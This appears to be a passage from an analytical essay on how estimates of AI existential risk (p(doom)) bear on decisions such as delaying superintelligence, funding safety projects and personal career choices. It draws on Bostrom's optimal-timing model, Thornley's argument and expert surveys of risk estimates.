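3. On average, the information is worth half of 2 points, or 1 point of survival.

US agencies' figures imply that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. At that rate, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth about $34 trillion to Americans alone. So it's reasonable to prefer a good estimate of the starting probability to billions of dollars, if a decision like this depends on it.

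The commenter asked for "robust broadly credible" values, though, and the value of an estimate depends on both qualities. Suppose a panel of experts gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. Acting on a report of 5% would gain 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 7, or 0.2 points, on average. The panel would report 5% half the time, so its work is worth 0.1 points, a tenth as much as certainty. If the panel were right less than about 78% of the time, its work would be worth nothing for this decision, because the government should reject the policy whatever the panel said. Credibility matters because the people in charge won't act on an estimate they don't believe, even if it is perfect.

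Information is also useless when every plausible answer leads to the same choice. Learning whether the risk is 20% or 99% wouldn't change the decision about this policy, which does harm at both. The starting probability also doesn't matter when deciding on a free safety measure that removes a tenth of the risk. The measure lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points if it starts at 5% and by 5 points if it starts at 50%, so the government should adopt it either way. harsimony was thinking mainly of alignment projects, which people fund hoping to reduce risk, so the starting probability understandably seemed unimportant.

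### How long to delay

The main real decision of this kind is whether to delay superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors want developers to take perhaps a decade, rather than a year, to move to superintelligence, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They argue that this would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence brings. But waiting also has drawbacks, and whether the benefits outweigh them depends on p.

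In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long a delay in developing superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering an operation. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will if left untreated, and waiting for a better surgeon only makes sense if the patient is likely to live long enough.

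The model assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk is below about 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, that threshold would fall to 33%.

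Next, suppose developers can wait while safety work reduces the risk by 10% of its current level each year. During a one-year delay, an average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying of something else.

- At a starting risk of 5%, the delay removes 0.5 points of AI risk. It costs about 2.4 points, because the people who die while waiting would have had a 95% chance of a very long life.
- At a starting risk of 50%, the delay removes 5 points and costs only about 1.25.

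So a year's delay is bad for existing people at 5% and good for them at 50%. It breaks even at just under 20%.

The best length of delay follows from the same comparison. If m<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m<sub>1</sub> is the rate after it, and λ is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, developers should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(λ + m<sub>0</sub>).

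With safety progress of 10% a year, λ is about 0.105 and the target risk is about 19%. With progress of 50% a year, the target risk is about 3%. The next table gives some of the delays calculated in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
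| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The starting risk matters a lot in some rows and little in others. Everyone who waits does so until the risk reaches the same target, so a higher p only makes the wait longer. If the risk halves every year, someone who starts at 99% waits one year longer than someone who starts at 50%. If it falls by 10% a year, someone who starts at 50% waits almost nine years longer than someone who starts at 20%.

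In Bostrom's model, at a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years if people care 3% less about each successive year. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. It rises to 8.4 years if people also dislike gambling with the years they already expect to have.

Bostrom also thinks safety work will speed up once researchers can study the actual system. In one scenario, AGI is ready now, and the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The best pause is 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years at both 20% and 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more. People who disagree about whether the risk is 20% or 50% could therefore agree on the pause. Based on results like this, he favours moving quickly to AGI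 and then pausing briefly before using it widely, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

To model an unknown starting risk, Bostrom gives equal weight to seven values from 1% to 99%, and lets developers test the system each time they have reduced its risk by another fifth. A system with a 50% risk fails each test half the time. In the scenario just described, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years, lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%, and raises the value of the outcome by 3.6%. If safety progress in the five-year phase is 10% a year instead of 5%, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk at launch, but still adds about 3% to the value. Developers can use the tests to decide when to stop waiting as well as when to wait, but as Bostrom says, the tests are useful only if the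 people in charge let the results change their decision.

### Who counts

The paper's most important assumption is that only existing people count. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the case for counting future generations to later work. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Another critic complained that the paper should have stated its main assumptions at the start. A defender pointed out that the title mentions existing people, and that governments usually give people in future millennia or other countries even less weight than Bostrom's model gives everyone now alive.

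Counting future people makes the best delay much longer. Suppose only humanity's survival matters, and the only drawback of waiting is a 0.1% chance each year that something else causes extinction. If safety work cuts AI risk by 10% a year, developers should then wait until that risk has fallen to about 0.9%. This takes about 16 years from a starting risk of 5%, 29 years from 20% and 38 years from 50%. The corresponding delays in Bostrom's model are zero, eight months and nine years. Whose lives count therefore affects the best delay more than whether p is 20% or 30%.

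*a simple model of agi deployment risk*, an earlier forum post, found a similar gap between selfish and impartial decisions. Its author was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and concluded that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept even more risk.

Another reader's objection is that Bostrom never estimates how likely a breakthrough against ageing is, which matters even if only existing people count. He says such a breakthrough could justify a much longer wait, perhaps 50 years, because most people alive today could still expect to see the end of it. In the first of his scenarios, reducing the ordinary death rate to the level he expects after superintelligence lengthens the best pause at 50% risk from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. The objection seems fair, since he models the speed of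 safety progress in much more detail.

### One person's chance of making a difference

A person choosing a career or a donation has much less influence than a government, and some people conclude that working on AI safety is a "Pascal's mugging". In a Pascal's mugging, someone talks you into giving up something valuable for a minuscule chance of an enormous reward. A common reply is that AI safety can't be one because p(doom) is high.

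Thornley, who wrote with Shulman on cost-benefit analysis, argued in 2026 that both sides are wrong, because what counts is the probability that *you* avert the catastrophe. In Thornley's example, everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send all of humanity to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land the right way if you hand over your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. Thornley thinks the probability of averting an AI catastrophe is high enough to act on, since the outcome is undecided and most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company.

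This agrees with the single-step model, but it doesn't settle how many percentage points of risk one person can remove. One reader objected that people who don't like donating to AI safety already think their chance of improving the outcome is too low. Thornley replied that this was his point, because people should argue about that chance rather than p(doom).

Another reader replied that a small chance of averting doom comes with a small chance of causing it. Most people in AI safety think some respected projects in the field make catastrophe more likely, though they disagree about which ones. Thornley accepted that people should take both chances into account.

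Once they do, p matters again. You can avert a catastrophe only if one was coming, and cause one only if it wasn't. Suppose a research project would rescue 3 in every 1,000 worlds that were heading for catastrophe, but ruin 1 in every 1,000 that would have survived, because it also speeds up AI. Its effect on the chance of survival is

0.003p − 0.001(1 − p).

This is a loss of 0.06 percentage points at a starting risk of 10% and a gain of 0.1 points at 50%. The project breaks even at 25%. Unlike faster development in the earlier example, it does harm when the risk is low and helps when the risk is high, because a pessimist has less to lose from a gamble. It is the kind of project harsimony had asked for, one that people should fund at a starting risk of 90% but not at 5%.

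### How far apart current estimates are

The decisions above break even at starting risks of about 15%, 20% and 25%. Some current estimates of AI risk are below 15%, and others are above 25%.

The broadest recent survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has run four rounds since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. One question asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (the 2023 round's wording, as given in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The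 median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least 25%.

The median had doubled from 5% in 2023, but the mean was already 16.2% that year, so average opinion moved much less than the median. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. The survey's organizers also think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

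In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about a different outcome, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. This threshold is much lower than extinction, but it excludes a loss of control in which nobody dies. The table compares these results with two others.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Estimate |
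|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100, if AI progress is slow | Median 2% |
| The same experts | May–June 2026 | The same outcome, if progress is rapid | Median 10% |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
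| 272 AI experts (Delphi study) | Late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for example, by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The last row comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds. Its figures are unsuitable as estimates of p because a $100 billion loss is far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

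Estimates also depend on who answers. People who attend a summit on existential risk presumably worry about it more than most. Before a public event at Harvard University, an audience that had chosen to come gave an average answer of 50.5% to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey.

Individual estimates are even further apart, and they rarely refer to the same period. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%, with no stated deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize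 for work that led to modern AI, thinks 10% within a decade is not unreasonable, but he told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026).

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed also disagreed about how fast AI should be developed. Asked what speed of global AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster than today, 29% chose the current speed and 34% chose slower.

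Even the choice of average can reverse a decision. The policy of faster development would add 1 percentage point to humanity's chance of survival at the survey's median of 10%, but subtract about 0.7 points at the mean of 18.3%. The policy's effect changes linearly with p, so a government that thought each researcher equally likely to be right should use the mean and reject the policy.
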